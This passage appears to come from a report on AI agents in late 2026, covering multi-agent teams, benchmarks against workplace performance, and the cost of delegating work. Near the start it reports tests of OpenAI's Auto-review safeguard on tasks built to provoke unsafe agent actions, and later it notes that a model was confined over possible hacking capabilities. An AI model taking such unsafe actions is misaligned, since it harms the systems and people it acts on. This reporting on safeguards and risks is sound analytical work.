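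Models are also taking over some of the coordination that developers previously had to build into the harness. The newsletter Latent Space, which had early access to GPT-6 Astra, reports that the model ran 20 to 50 sub-agents at once and stayed coherent over very long runs. This is a tester's impression without a comparison.

The controlled studies provide little evidence about runs that long. Their hardest bug fixes mostly take a person one to four hours, which is why mini-SWE-agent could do so well without compaction. Even on these tasks, Qwen3.8-27B overflowed its context window on 11 of 45 in one run, although the other harnesses failed most of those 11 too. For work lasting days, the evidence that notes, progress files and restarts help still comes mainly from the companies that build them.

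Both views are partly right because parts of the harness do different jobs. Resets, short stages and elaborate tools compensate for a model's weaknesses, and can become unnecessary once those weaknesses are gone. Storage, recovery from crashes and limits on access do things a model can't do by itself, however capable it is.

OpenAI tested Auto-review, a Codex safeguard that can refuse an agent's actions, on computer tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour. It cut the rate of unsafe outcomes from 22.0% to 4.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 2.4% to 1.8% for GPT-6 Astra. Astra, the newer model, had a lower rate of unsafe outcomes without the check than Sol had with it. An employer who gives Astra access to a live database would still have good reason to keep the check, since it removed a quarter of that model's unsafe outcomes in the test.

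## When do several agents work better than one?

Several agents do better than one when the work divides into independent parts, especially if it doesn't fit in one context window. In a controlled comparison of models from 2025, teams of agents raised success on financial research by up to 81% and lowered it on step-by-step planning by 39% to 70%. Teams usually use more tokens, so some of their reported advantage comes from extra computation.

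### A market survey of twenty companies

A manager asks for a survey of twenty competitors, with each one's revenue, prices, main products and recent news. The orchestrator writes a short brief for each company and uses a tool call to start a sub-agent to research it. Each sub-agent begins with only its brief in its context window and returns a summary. The orchestrator merges the twenty summaries into a table and writes the conclusions.

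The most obvious gain is time. OpenAI's *Multi-agent*, the documentation for running sub-agents with GPT-6 Astra, gives a default limit of six sub-agents at once. If a task covers 20 companies and each takes ten minutes, one agent needs three hours and 20 minutes, while six working at once need about 40 minutes.

The other big gain is room in the context window. If the material on each company comes to 60,000 tokens, a single agent would have to read 1.2 million, more than the largest Claude models can hold at once. With sub-agents, each window holds 60,000 tokens, and the orchestrator receives perhaps 30,000 tokens of summaries. One sub-agent can also get instructions for reading stock-exchange filings and another for finding a private company's accounts, so neither window has to include both sets.

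Splitting the survey among sub-agents can even reduce the number of tokens sent, because the harness resends the history at every round and each sub-agent's history stays short. If each company takes 12 rounds and each round adds 5,000 tokens, twenty sub-agents process about 7.8 million tokens in total. One agent working through all 240 rounds would process about 145 million without compaction. Compaction and the reuse of earlier computation shrink that difference a lot, but a team doesn't necessarily cost more than a single agent.

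The losses come from what the sub-agents don't know about one another's work. One may report revenue for the calendar year and another for a financial year that ends in June. If two of the competitors merged in March, two sub-agents may each count the combined company's sales. Every row of the table could be correct by itself and the ranking still be wrong. *Global Coherence* (2026) gives a formal account of such failures. In its experiments, changing how the models reasoned didn't remove the failures, but making one part of the system responsible for the missing shared information did. For the survey, the orchestrator could set the currency, the period and the definition of revenue in one file before any sub-agent starts, and only the orchestrator would be allowed to change that file.

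Summaries also lose information that matters only in combination. A sub-agent might leave out its company's new supplier as a minor detail. If eight of the twenty companies have switched to the same supplier, that could be the most important finding in the survey, and nobody would see it.

The orchestrator also has to check whether the sub-agents have finished. OpenAI warns that a sub-agent may not have completed its task when the harness reports a completed "wait" action. An orchestrator that doesn't check could therefore write its conclusions with two companies missing.

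### Why a financial model is harder to divide

A financial model of one company also has distinct parts, such as revenue, costs, debt, tax and a valuation, but they depend on each other. Costs depend on how much the company sells, tax depends on profit, and the valuation depends on all the other parts. A sub-agent has to guess the cash flows if it starts on the valuation early, and it saves no time if it waits for them.

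Agents working on separate parts can also make conflicting assumptions. The agent forecasting revenue may assume that the company opens ten new shops, while the agent forecasting debt assumes that it borrows nothing to build them. Each assumption is reasonable by itself, and the spreadsheet will still add up, so the conflict can go unnoticed. A wrong revenue figure also does more damage here than in the survey, where it would affect only one row.

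OpenAI advises leaving short tasks and steps that depend on each other to the main agent, and warns that agents editing the same files must coordinate their changes. For a financial model, one agent would make the assumptions and build the spreadsheet, but sub-agents could still help by collecting figures on comparable companies beforehand or checking formulas afterwards.

### Anthropic and Cognition disagree, then converge

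In June 2025, two companies made opposite cases about whether several agents work better than one. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* described the software behind Claude's research feature. A lead agent plans the search, starts several sub-agents that look for information in parallel, and combines what they find. A separate agent then adds the citations. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent*, a system with Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as sub-agents scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone on Anthropic's internal tests.

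That is a relative gain, so it could mean going from 20% to 38% or from 50% to 95%. One of Anthropic's examples closely resembles the market survey. The task was to find the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500. The team of agents divided up the companies and found the answers, while a single agent searched them one at a time and failed. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), who had been sceptical of such systems, wrote that the post had won him over.

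But the comparison didn't hold the amount of computing equal. *Evaluating the hype insights on multi agent system* quotes Anthropic as saying that its agents typically used about four times as many tokens as a chat, and its multi-agent systems about 15 times as many. A multi-agent system therefore used nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent. Anthropic also reported that on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Token use, the number of tool calls and the choice of model together explained 95%. Separate context windows were largely a way to use more tokens on a question than one agent could.

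Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, published "Don't Build Multi-Agents" that same month. Its co-founder Walden Yan argued that every action involves unstated decisions, and that agents working separately will make incompatible ones. In his example of copying the mobile game *Flappy Bird*, one sub-agent builds a background in the style of *Super Mario*, another builds a bird that doesn't match it, and a third has to combine the two. *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), jxnl.co's write-up of a session with Yan, compares the process to a game of telephone, with information lost at each handover. According to *Cognition / Devin*, Yan's remedy was to give an agent the full record of earlier work, because a single message leaves out the decisions behind it.

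The positions were closer than the titles suggest. Anthropic also considered tasks with many dependencies a poor fit for teams, and thought most coding had less work that agents could do in parallel than research did. Plushcap's *How and when to build multi agent systems*, which summarises an article by the software company LangChain, attributes the difference to whether agents are mainly reading or writing. Many agents can read at the same time without interfering with each other, but what they write has to fit together.

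In April 2026, Cognition (2026) announced that it had partly changed its mind and now used several agents for a few purposes in Devin. ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026) describes these uses. One agent writes code and another reviews it, a small model gets help with hard problems from a larger "smart friend", and a managing agent delegates work. Only one agent at a time changes the code. This design keeps Yan's main point, since the extra agents contribute advice and information while a single agent makes the decisions that have to be consistent with each other.

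### Comparisons with the same computing budget

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Kim, Gu and colleagues from Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tried to separate the effect of teamwork from that of extra computing. They tested nine models on six kinds of task. All the systems had the same tools and prompts, and an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt.

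The paper compares a single agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents work alone and the harness joins their answers. A centralised team has an orchestrator that directs the other agents and checks their work. In a decentralised team, the agents debate as equals. A hybrid team has both an orchestrator and direct messages between sub-agents. The table shows average success rates, some calculated from the relative changes the paper reports.

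| Tasks | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial research | 34.9% | 63.1% (centralised) | about 55% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | 34.7% (decentralised) | about 21% |
| Common business tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% (decentralised) | about 56% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | 35.0% (independent) | 27.8% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) | 44.4% |
| Planning in the game *Minecraft* | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) | 17.0% |

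The financial tasks divide well. One agent could study regulatory news, another the company's filings and a third its operations, whereas a single agent worked through these sources in turn and covered too few. The *Minecraft* tasks divide badly. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, but only the third agent's work was necessary, because looking up the recipe took one step and every agent could already see the inventory.

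Across all the tasks and designs, using a team lowered performance by an average of 0.3%, so without knowing the task, there was no reason to expect more agents to help.

Despite their nominally equal budgets, centralised teams must have used about three times as many tokens as single agents, presumably because messages and repeated prompts don't count as reasoning. The teams succeeded about as often overall (46.3% against 46.6%) but had less than a third as many successes per 1,000 tokens. Their extra tokens make their losses more convincing and their gain on financial research less so.

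Coordination also took up turns, the exchanges in which an agent reasons and gets a response. A single agent averaged 7.2 turns per task, a centralised team 27.7 and a hybrid team 44.3. Those turns shared a budget of 4,800 reasoning tokens, so each had to be short. That budget is realistic for crafting a wall but too small for a market survey, where each sub-agent might read more than ten times as many tokens.

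Kim and colleagues also propose a rule of thumb that teams of agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This is plausible, because a stronger agent leaves fewer mistakes for the others to correct, but the evidence for the exact threshold is weak. It comes from six benchmarks, one of which (common business tasks) goes against the rule, and the relevant statistical effect is no longer significant once the analysis accounts for the small number of benchmarks. Whether a task can be divided among agents is a better guide for employers than this threshold.

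Dividing work among agents helps even less when the work is only thinking. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave one agent and five team designs the same number of thinking tokens to answer questions that require combining several facts. With 1,000 tokens, the single agent averaged 41.8% and the best team design, a debate, averaged 38.8%. With 10,000, the single agent scored 42.6% and the best team scored 42.3%, effectively a tie. A chain of agents that passed messages from one step to the next stayed about four points behind.

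Tran and Kiela explain this with a theorem from information theory. If Y is the right answer, C is everything a single agent can see, and M is a message written from C, then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A message can leave out something useful about the answer, but it can't add anything that wasn't in its source. An agent that reads only the message therefore can't do better than an ideal agent that reads everything.

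Real models, however, use their context imperfectly, and the theorem doesn't rule out a team outperforming a single agent that uses its context poorly. Tran and Kiela tested this by replacing part of the text with random words. The single agent did better when they replaced 30% of the text, and the chain of agents did clearly better at 70%. The theorem also assumes that C already contains the evidence. In a market survey, sub-agents fetch documents that a single agent might never reach, so the team can have more information.

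Of 1,175 questions given to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the single agent correctly answered 124 that the chain missed, and the chain correctly answered 72 that the single agent missed. The chain considered about twice as many people, places and other entities, which helped when the single agent hadn't looked far enough, but it was also more likely to drift away from the question. Anyone who could tell which answer to trust would raise the success rate from 33% to 39%, but they would have to run both.

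Other papers reach similar conclusions about older designs. *ToMAS* (2026) reviews comparisons at matched cost and finds that the simpler system generally performs better. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites evidence that single agents with the same tools and documents often perform as well as teams for much less money. It also cites a problem specific to debates, where pressure to agree can make an agent abandon a correct minority view.

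### How errors pass between agents

The best-known figure from Kim and colleagues is that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for centralised teams. These numbers estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on the tokens in each run, not how many more tasks the teams failed. The teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents. Independent teams failed 63% of tasks on average, and single agents 53%.

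The direction of the result still makes sense. An independent team has nobody to compare the answers, so one member's mistake goes straight into the team's output. Forgetting a fact established earlier, a common error, occurred at a rate of 15.8% to 25.2% in single agents but 8.3% in teams with an orchestrator checking the work. Adding more channels of communication brought new failures, such as misread messages and conflicts over who does what, which occurred at a rate of 1.8% in centralised teams and 12.4% in hybrid ones.

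*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is the standard catalogue of such problems. It covers 1,642 runs of seven multi-agent systems, which failed between 41% and 86.7% of the time, and lists 14 kinds of failure in three groups.

| Group | Share of failures | Example from the market survey |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44% | A sub-agent researches the same company twice |
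| Misalignment between agents | 32% | A sub-agent doesn't ask which year's revenue to use |
| Checking the result | 24% | The orchestrator accepts a table with a company missing |

Many of these failures can also happen with a single agent. The most common, at about 16%, was repeating a completed step. Clearer instructions raised one programming system's success rate by 9.4 percentage points, and a redesigned workflow raised it by 15.6. Better organisation therefore helped but didn't make the system dependable. The runs used models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the failure rates are weak evidence of how agents perform in late 2026.

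The categories have stayed useful longer than the rates. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) used them to study agents that consult a stronger model, like Cognition's "smart friend". On programming tasks, agents often ignored advice when they didn't decide for themselves when to get it, which wastes the money spent on a better adviser. They ignored it much less often in simulated customer service.

Cemri and colleagues' list is far from complete. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) collected failures that developers had reported on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and found that 63% were of types the list doesn't cover. The mix of failures also varies by system. In *Efficient Failure Management for Multi-Agent Systems with Reasoning Trace Representation* (2026), splitting the task badly caused 34% of the failures in one programming system and none in the other two systems. The 34% is imprecise because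 it comes from only about 29 failures, but the difference suggests that developers have to test a team of agents to find its weak point.

### Large teams in 2026

Most of these experiments used a handful of agents. Kim and colleagues tried up to nine and found that Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, while a decentralised team of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer. Their data imply that doubling the size of a team roughly triples the number of turns, mainly because agents spend more time on each other's messages. An orchestrator can avoid much of this growth by keeping its sub-agents from messaging each other, since each extra sub-agent then adds only a brief and a summary.

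Products now run much larger teams in this way. Latent Space reports that its testers saw GPT-6 Astra manage 20 to 50 agents at once. The main agent watched the others' progress, stopped and restarted groups of them, and checked the results. The tasks included labelling data and running many experiments side by side, which suit this approach. The testers estimated that each Astra agent costs about $6 an hour, so a team of 20 to 50 would cost $120 to $300 an hour.

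Cheaper sub-agents can lower the cost of using several agents. claudefa.st's *Multi agent orchestration cost*, an unofficial guide, reports that Claude Fable 5 directing the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 achieved 96% of the score on BrowseComp at 46% of the cost. Each problem involved reading about 31 million tokens, so delegating the reading saved a lot of money. On small tasks, delegating raised the cost because the orchestrator's own work made up too much of the total.

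Using a cheap sub-agent is risky if the orchestrator can't tell when the sub-agent's summary is wrong. On a similar web-search test, Kim and colleagues found that strong sub-agents under a weak orchestrator did better than weak sub-agents under a strong one. The test used 2025 models with very small budgets, and a modern orchestrator may be better at catching bad work. For the market survey, a sensible compromise is to have cheap agents collect the figures and have the stronger model open the original source for any figure that affects the conclusions.

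In software, where the parts have to fit together, the evidence for using several agents is weaker than the enthusiasm for it. Osmani, in *The Code Agent Orchestra*, asserts that three focused agents consistently beat one that works three times as long. Kim and colleagues found that every kind of team did slightly worse than a single agent at fixing bugs, although a bug fix is much smaller than the projects Osmani has in mind. For larger projects, *Existing agent systems*, an anonymous survey, says that the coding company Cursor tried agents of equal rank that had to lock files while working on them, but this broke down as the team grew. Cursor got better results with separate planners, workers and judges, according to the survey.

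Even an up-to-date orchestrator can organise a lot of useless work. In September 2026, the programmer Armin Ronacher asked Astra to create a version of the Python programming language with two substantial new features, and let it choose its workflow and start sub-agents. After 35 hours and about four billion tokens, it had produced a lot of code but, in Ronacher's words, "absolutely nothing of value". Ronacher later had the same problems when using Astra for ordinary programming, so the sub-agents may not have caused them. But they let Astra use far more tokens before anyone looked at the result.

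## Do deployed agents perform as well as their benchmark scores suggest?

Agents usually achieve less at work than their benchmark scores suggest, at least when nobody helps them. Inside OpenAI in October 2026, agents working without human intervention completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Maintainers of three software projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written code changes that passed a standard automated test. But a worker using an agent can supply missing facts and correct its mistakes, so a task the agent can't finish alone may still get done.

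### What OpenAI and Google found in their own companies

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) described how the company's research staff use coding agents. An AI classifier went through their sessions, estimated how long each task would take a person, and judged whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks with an uncertain outcome.

On November 18, 2026, OpenAI published *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, a sequel with the same main title as its predecessor. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the sequel's estimates of how often agents succeeded without human intervention.

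| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The type of task mattered more than its length. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded alone on 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, calls the second result a 75% failure rate, which overstates failure because the 75% includes tasks that an agent finished after a person corrected it.

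In the six months before the September post, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, so counting only unaided successes leaves out most of these tasks. Human help also explains how OpenAI could announce that it had built an automated "research intern" able to do some tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days, since the company defines the intern as working under human direction.

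EconoTimes also reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they give agents, so the rise since March doesn't measure capability alone. The table understates the improvement if researchers now hand over harder four-hour tasks, and overstates it if they have learned which tasks to avoid.

Google's more cautious *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October with one of the company's leading models, finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. Some parts of the research are becoming automated, but people remain involved.

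### Are METR's horizons 33 times too long?

Naam compared the two companies' internal data with METR's time horizons. At 80% success, Naam's METR-based estimates are 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam also puts the METR-style horizon of the best models on September 1 at 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. These last two ratios imply internal 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

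OpenAI's percentages allow a rough check. Fitting METR's type of curve to the two groups of tasks, with each group placed at the geometric middle of its range, gives these horizons for unaided work:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October estimate of 16 minutes is close to the 12 minutes implied by Naam's ratios. But agents succeeded less than half the time on the tasks used to make that estimate, so it is itself an extrapolation to much shorter tasks.

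Naam argues that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. The rough fit also shows little growth at 80%, but the 50% horizon doubled about every five months. That is slower than the latest estimate of METR's trend, 3.6 months, but faster than the original estimate of seven months. Agents at OpenAI seem to have improved quickly on long tasks while remaining unreliable on short ones.

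The METR side of the comparison also relies on extrapolation. Naam estimates a model's horizon on METR's tasks from its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The two measures don't move exactly together. Epoch AI found that growth in the best index score sped up by 90% in April 2024, while growth in METR's horizons sped up by 40% that October. Because horizons grow exponentially, an error of a few points on the index can greatly change the estimated horizon.

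The ratio of 33 looks more credible than the ratio of 133. To get 33, Naam matched the METR estimate to the models used inside the company, which implies an 80% horizon of about 6.6 hours. METR's 50% horizon for GPT-6 Astra is reportedly about 40 hours, and its 50% horizons have typically been four to six times as long as its 80% horizons, so Astra's 80% horizon would probably be 7 to 10 hours. The ratio of 133 implies an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which would normally go with a 50% horizon of well over 100 hours, far above the 40 hours reported for Astra.

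Even the smaller ratio compares two different kinds of measurement.

| | METR's horizons | OpenAI's internal figures |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | A fixed collection with written instructions | Whatever researchers asked for |
| Human time | Timed newcomers or expert estimates | An AI model's estimate |
| Success | Mostly a program's score | An AI model's judgement of the outcome |
| Help from people | None available | Available, but a task that needed it doesn't count |

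METR and OpenAI may base their human times on different kinds of workers, which could explain much of the gap. METR times newcomers, and in its original 2025 paper, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers to fix the same problems in METR's own code. OpenAI says only that its classifier estimates the time "a human" would take. If that means an experienced colleague, a 12-minute task at OpenAI would take a METR newcomer between one hour and 3.6 hours, and the ratio of 33 would shrink to between 2 and 7.

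An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to tasks that nobody could complete as requested, perhaps because a file no longer exists or the researcher has dropped the idea. Naam lists impossible tasks among critics' objections. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of eight hours and an 80% horizon of two hours. If 15% of requests are impossible, the first falls to 5.6 hours and the second to 30 minutes. METR removes broken tasks from its collection where it can, but nobody screens a researcher's daily requests this way.

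These objections don't undermine Naam's broader point that tests scored by a program favour clear-cut tasks. But the ratio of 33 doesn't mean agents are 33 times less capable at work, and it covers only two companies. Naam complains that Anthropic, whose models lead several of the tests, hasn't released data of similar quality.

### Code that passes the tests but not the review

Software allows a more direct comparison because the same work can go through both an automated test and a human review. METR (2026) made this comparison in March using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of bugs from open-source projects. The benchmark counts a fix as successful if the project's tests then pass. In practice, a maintainer must also approve the change before it is added to the project.

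METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects to review 296 AI-written changes. The changes covered 95 problems and came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change, and METR asked them to review it as they normally would. They either accepted it or asked for revisions and gave a reason.

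They also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had accepted years before, and this time accepted only 68%. A rejection therefore doesn't prove that a change was unusable, since maintainers disagree about style and other details. METR allowed for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate scored 50%.

After this adjustment, the acceptance rate was still 24 percentage points below the automated score on average (35 points without it), and maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. METR also tried a more lenient standard, counting a change as acceptable if the maintainer considered it at least 80% of the way there. About half of the changes that passed the tests still fell short.

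Some of the rejected changes were correct but badly written or didn't follow the project's conventions. Others broke another part of the software or didn't solve the problem, even though they had passed the tests. The reasons for rejection shifted as models improved. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the acceptance rate hardly rose, but many changes that would previously have failed the tests now failed only on code quality, which would raise an automated score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly in code quality, which an automated score would mostly miss.

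METR told the maintainers to ignore the absence of tests that a project would normally require, which favoured the agents. But it also put the agents at a disadvantage by giving each a single attempt, whereas a human contributor would usually get comments and revise the work. METR therefore doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, and thinks better instructions might fix many of the problems.

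The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old, so the figure of one half may not apply to the agents of late 2026. METR found some evidence that acceptance was rising about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference was no longer significant when METR included only models that were the best at their release.

A stricter standard can also shorten a time horizon much more than it lowers a success rate. If maintainers accepted half of the passing changes regardless of task length, even an agent that passed every test would have only 50% of its changes accepted, so it would have no 80% time horizon.

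### How far agents go before a person steps in

Companies often don't let agents attempt the long runs that METR measures. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 306 people who build or run agents and studied 20 cases in detail. It found that 68% of the agents in use took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, and 74% of the teams relied mainly on people to evaluate the results. Reliability was the developers' biggest problem.

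Developers keep runs short partly because errors add up over a long run. A developer who checks the agent's work every ten steps can catch a mistake before the agent builds on it. The ten-step limit is therefore a poor guide to what the same model could do if the developer let it continue.

Anthropic found a similar pattern among its own users in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). Claude Code typically worked for about 45 seconds before it finished or stopped for the user. The longest runs, about one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. These figures measure how long the agent ran, not how long a person would need for the same work, but most users were not giving it tasks that would take a person an afternoon.

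New users let Claude Code act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They had apparently moved from approving every action in advance to watching the run and stepping in when something looked wrong. An interruption therefore doesn't always indicate a failure, since it may be how an experienced user supervises.

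Users have since begun asking agents to do longer tasks. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that, by May 2026, 70.2% of a sample of individual Codex users had asked for at least one task that would take a person more than an hour, and 25.6% had asked for one that would take more than eight hours. Researchers from Columbia, Duke and the University of Pennsylvania worked with OpenAI on the underlying study, according to Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026).

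These figures describe what people asked for, not what they received. A user who made one long request counts in the group, no matter how many short ones they also made. An AI model estimated the lengths from a random sample of 0.1% of users, and OpenAI treats the results as a rough indication.

People also use agents for a wider range of tasks now. Between August 2025 and early June 2026, the number of individual Codex users who weren't developers grew 137-fold, from a small base. Inside OpenAI, programming made up more than a quarter of what people in business roles did with Codex, work they might previously have had to request from an engineer. OpenAI's researchers mostly use agents to write code, and increasingly for technical help and monitoring experiments. High-level planning accounts for very little of the agents' output, so people still decide what to work on.

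Heavy use doesn't prove good results either. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were running agents for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, but that total includes agents working in parallel and runs that came to nothing. Use was more limited elsewhere. In a McKinsey survey from November 2025, reported by Fortune (2025), most businesses weren't yet using agents, and fewer than a quarter had deployed them at scale for even one purpose.

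### Why work is harder than a test

One reason agents do worse in deployment than on benchmarks is that they lack knowledge nobody has written down, and METR's code study gives the clearest evidence of this. A maintainer knows how the project's code should be organised and which shortcuts caused trouble before, but the tests cover little of that knowledge. Similarly, an analyst may know that the board dislikes pie charts and that the southern region always corrects its figures on the third of the month. An agent with only the request and the sales folder could produce an accurate report that the manager still sends back.

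Requirements also change during real work, unlike the goal of a benchmark task. A manager who sees the first regional totals may decide to compare profits instead of sales. If the agent then needs a new instruction, OpenAI's method would presumably count it as an intervention, even though the agent made no mistake. Longer tasks might need more help partly because they leave more time for someone to change their mind.

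Old systems cause a different problem. A company may keep its customer records in a 1990s program whose field names only two employees understand. An agent can often click through the program, but it can't infer from the screen that "Status 7" means the customer has died. Agents can still work well with some untidy systems. OpenAI's staff report that coding agents are especially good at troubleshooting the company's internal research infrastructure, where they can investigate error messages and code.

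Sometimes an agent could do the work but doesn't have permission. A company might let it read invoices but not pay them, or deny it access to salary data. An agent's abilities can also be a reason to restrict it. In August, OpenAI confined Astra to higher-security research environments after preliminary evidence that it might have critical hacking capabilities. Benchmark developers normally grant every permission a task needs, so their scores don't account for these restrictions.

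Liability gives companies another reason to keep a person involved. In February 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for wrong information its website chatbot had given a passenger about bereavement fares. The sum was small, but a company whose agent issues refunds or drafts contracts risks being liable for larger ones. It may require an employee to sign off on the agent's work even where the agent is usually right. The agent would then look less autonomous in usage data than on a test, though its work might be just as good.

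OpenAI's success rates don't show how much each of these causes contributes. Better models should make fewer mistakes from poor inference, but they still won't have access to preferences a manager has never expressed, or the authority to approve payments that company rules reserve for employees.

### When products do more than tests show

Users can supply much of what the agent lacks. A maintainer could reply to a rejected change with "use the existing function for this", and the agent could revise it in minutes. Suppose the maintainer would accept half of the agent's first attempts, and each round of comments makes half of the remaining ones acceptable. The acceptance rate would then rise from 50% on the first attempt, which is all the benchmark would have recorded, to 75% after one round and 88% after two.

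Users also choose which tasks to delegate, while a benchmark's mix of tasks is fixed. At OpenAI's rates of 79% for monitoring and 25% for code that runs finished models, an agent given equal numbers of each task would succeed alone 52% of the time. If nine tasks in ten were monitoring, it would succeed 74% of the time. A user who learns the agent's weak points can avoid them, provided they stay the same from one attempt to the next.

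Some tests are also too strict. OpenAI notes that open-source developers write tests to check one specific change, often after long discussions, so an agent that solves the problem in a different but valid way may fail. This effect seems minor on SWE-bench Verified, where people had screened the tests for this fault. METR's maintainers looked at failed changes for 27 problems and found only one where the test had rejected a valid solution.

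Agents also help in ways that benchmarks don't measure. They can save someone from having to ask a colleague for technical support, even if they don't complete a whole research project. Several OpenAI teams have held office hours for colleagues whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance has declined during 2026, and one team has stopped holding them. Researchers are also posting fewer requests in one of the main internal channels for technical support, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where requests have risen to make up the difference.

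OpenAI's researchers find coding agents useful even though the agents complete fewer than half of their two-to-four-hour tasks alone. EconoTimes reported that the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, to keep the best coding agents. The question was hypothetical, however, and researchers at an AI company are not typical office workers.

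## When does an imperfect agent still save labour?

An imperfect agent saves labour if checking its work and redoing its failures takes less time than doing the task by hand, and if the mistakes nobody catches do little damage. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time can cut the expected human time for an eight-hour task to about three hours. If each missed mistake does enough damage, using the same agent is equivalent to more than ten hours of work. In randomised trials, AI made experienced programmers 19% slower in early 2025, and a newer model nearly halved the time people needed for one research task in 2026.

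### The expected cost of one delegated task

Suppose an analyst takes eight hours to write a quarterly report, and the manager gives the job to an agent instead. The analyst spends an hour checking the agent's version. If the analyst finds a serious fault, they write the report from scratch. If they miss it, the report goes to the board with the fault in it.

The expected cost depends on five quantities:

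- H is the time to do the task by hand, here 8 hours.
- V is the time to check the agent's work, here 1 hour. It should also include the time to write the request.
- p is the agent's success rate, here 80%.
- m is the share of failures that the check misses, here 10%.
- L is the loss from a missed failure, converted into hours of work.

The analyst always spends V. The agent fails with probability 1 − p. The check catches a share 1 − m of those failures, which cost H each, and misses the rest, which cost L each. The expected cost is therefore

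C = V + (1 − p)(1 − m)H + (1 − p)mL

If an hour of the analyst's time costs $50, a loss of 40 hours is $2,000 and a loss of 400 hours is $20,000.

| | L = 40 hours | L = 400 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Checking | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Redoing failures that the check catches | 1.44 | 1.44 |
| Losses from missed failures | 0.80 | 8.00 |
| Expected cost in hours | 3.24 | 10.44 |

Delegation saves almost five hours in the first case and wastes more than two in the second. It breaks even when L is 278 hours. Only one report in 50 goes out with a mistake, but when L is 400 hours, those reports account for about three-quarters of the total hours under delegation.

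The right amount of checking also depends on L, the number of hours lost to a missed mistake. Suppose a second hour of checking halves the share of missed failures to 5%. If L is 400 hours, the expected total time falls to 7.52 hours, and delegating barely saves time. If L is 40, the total rises to 3.92 hours, so the second hour isn't worth spending. If L is below about 13.6 hours, the manager does best not to check at all.

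The next table gives the success rate at which delegation breaks even, with H at 8 hours and m at 10%.

| Loss from a missed failure | 1 hour of checking | 4 hours of checking |
|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | 38% | 64% |
| 400 hours | 85% | 92% |
| 4,000 hours | 98.3% | 99.0% |

An agent can therefore save labour long before its work is good enough to use unchecked. If the agent's stated confidence distinguished its good results from its bad ones, people would have less to check, and the agent could save labour at an even lower success rate.

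A more capable agent can also be worse overall if its remaining mistakes are harder to see. Suppose the success rate rises from 80% to 90%, but the check misses 40% of failures instead of 10%. The share of reports that go out wrong doubles from 2% to 4%, and with L at 400 hours, the expected time per report rises from 10.44 hours to 17.48.

The comparison so far assumes that the analyst makes no mistakes, which biases it against the agent. If 1% of the analyst's reports contain an undetected mistake that wastes 400 hours, writing a report by hand takes 12 hours on average, including the time lost to mistakes. Delegating takes 11.16 hours, including the analyst's mistakes in the reports they rewrite, so it saves labour.

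### The agent's price and cheaper repairs

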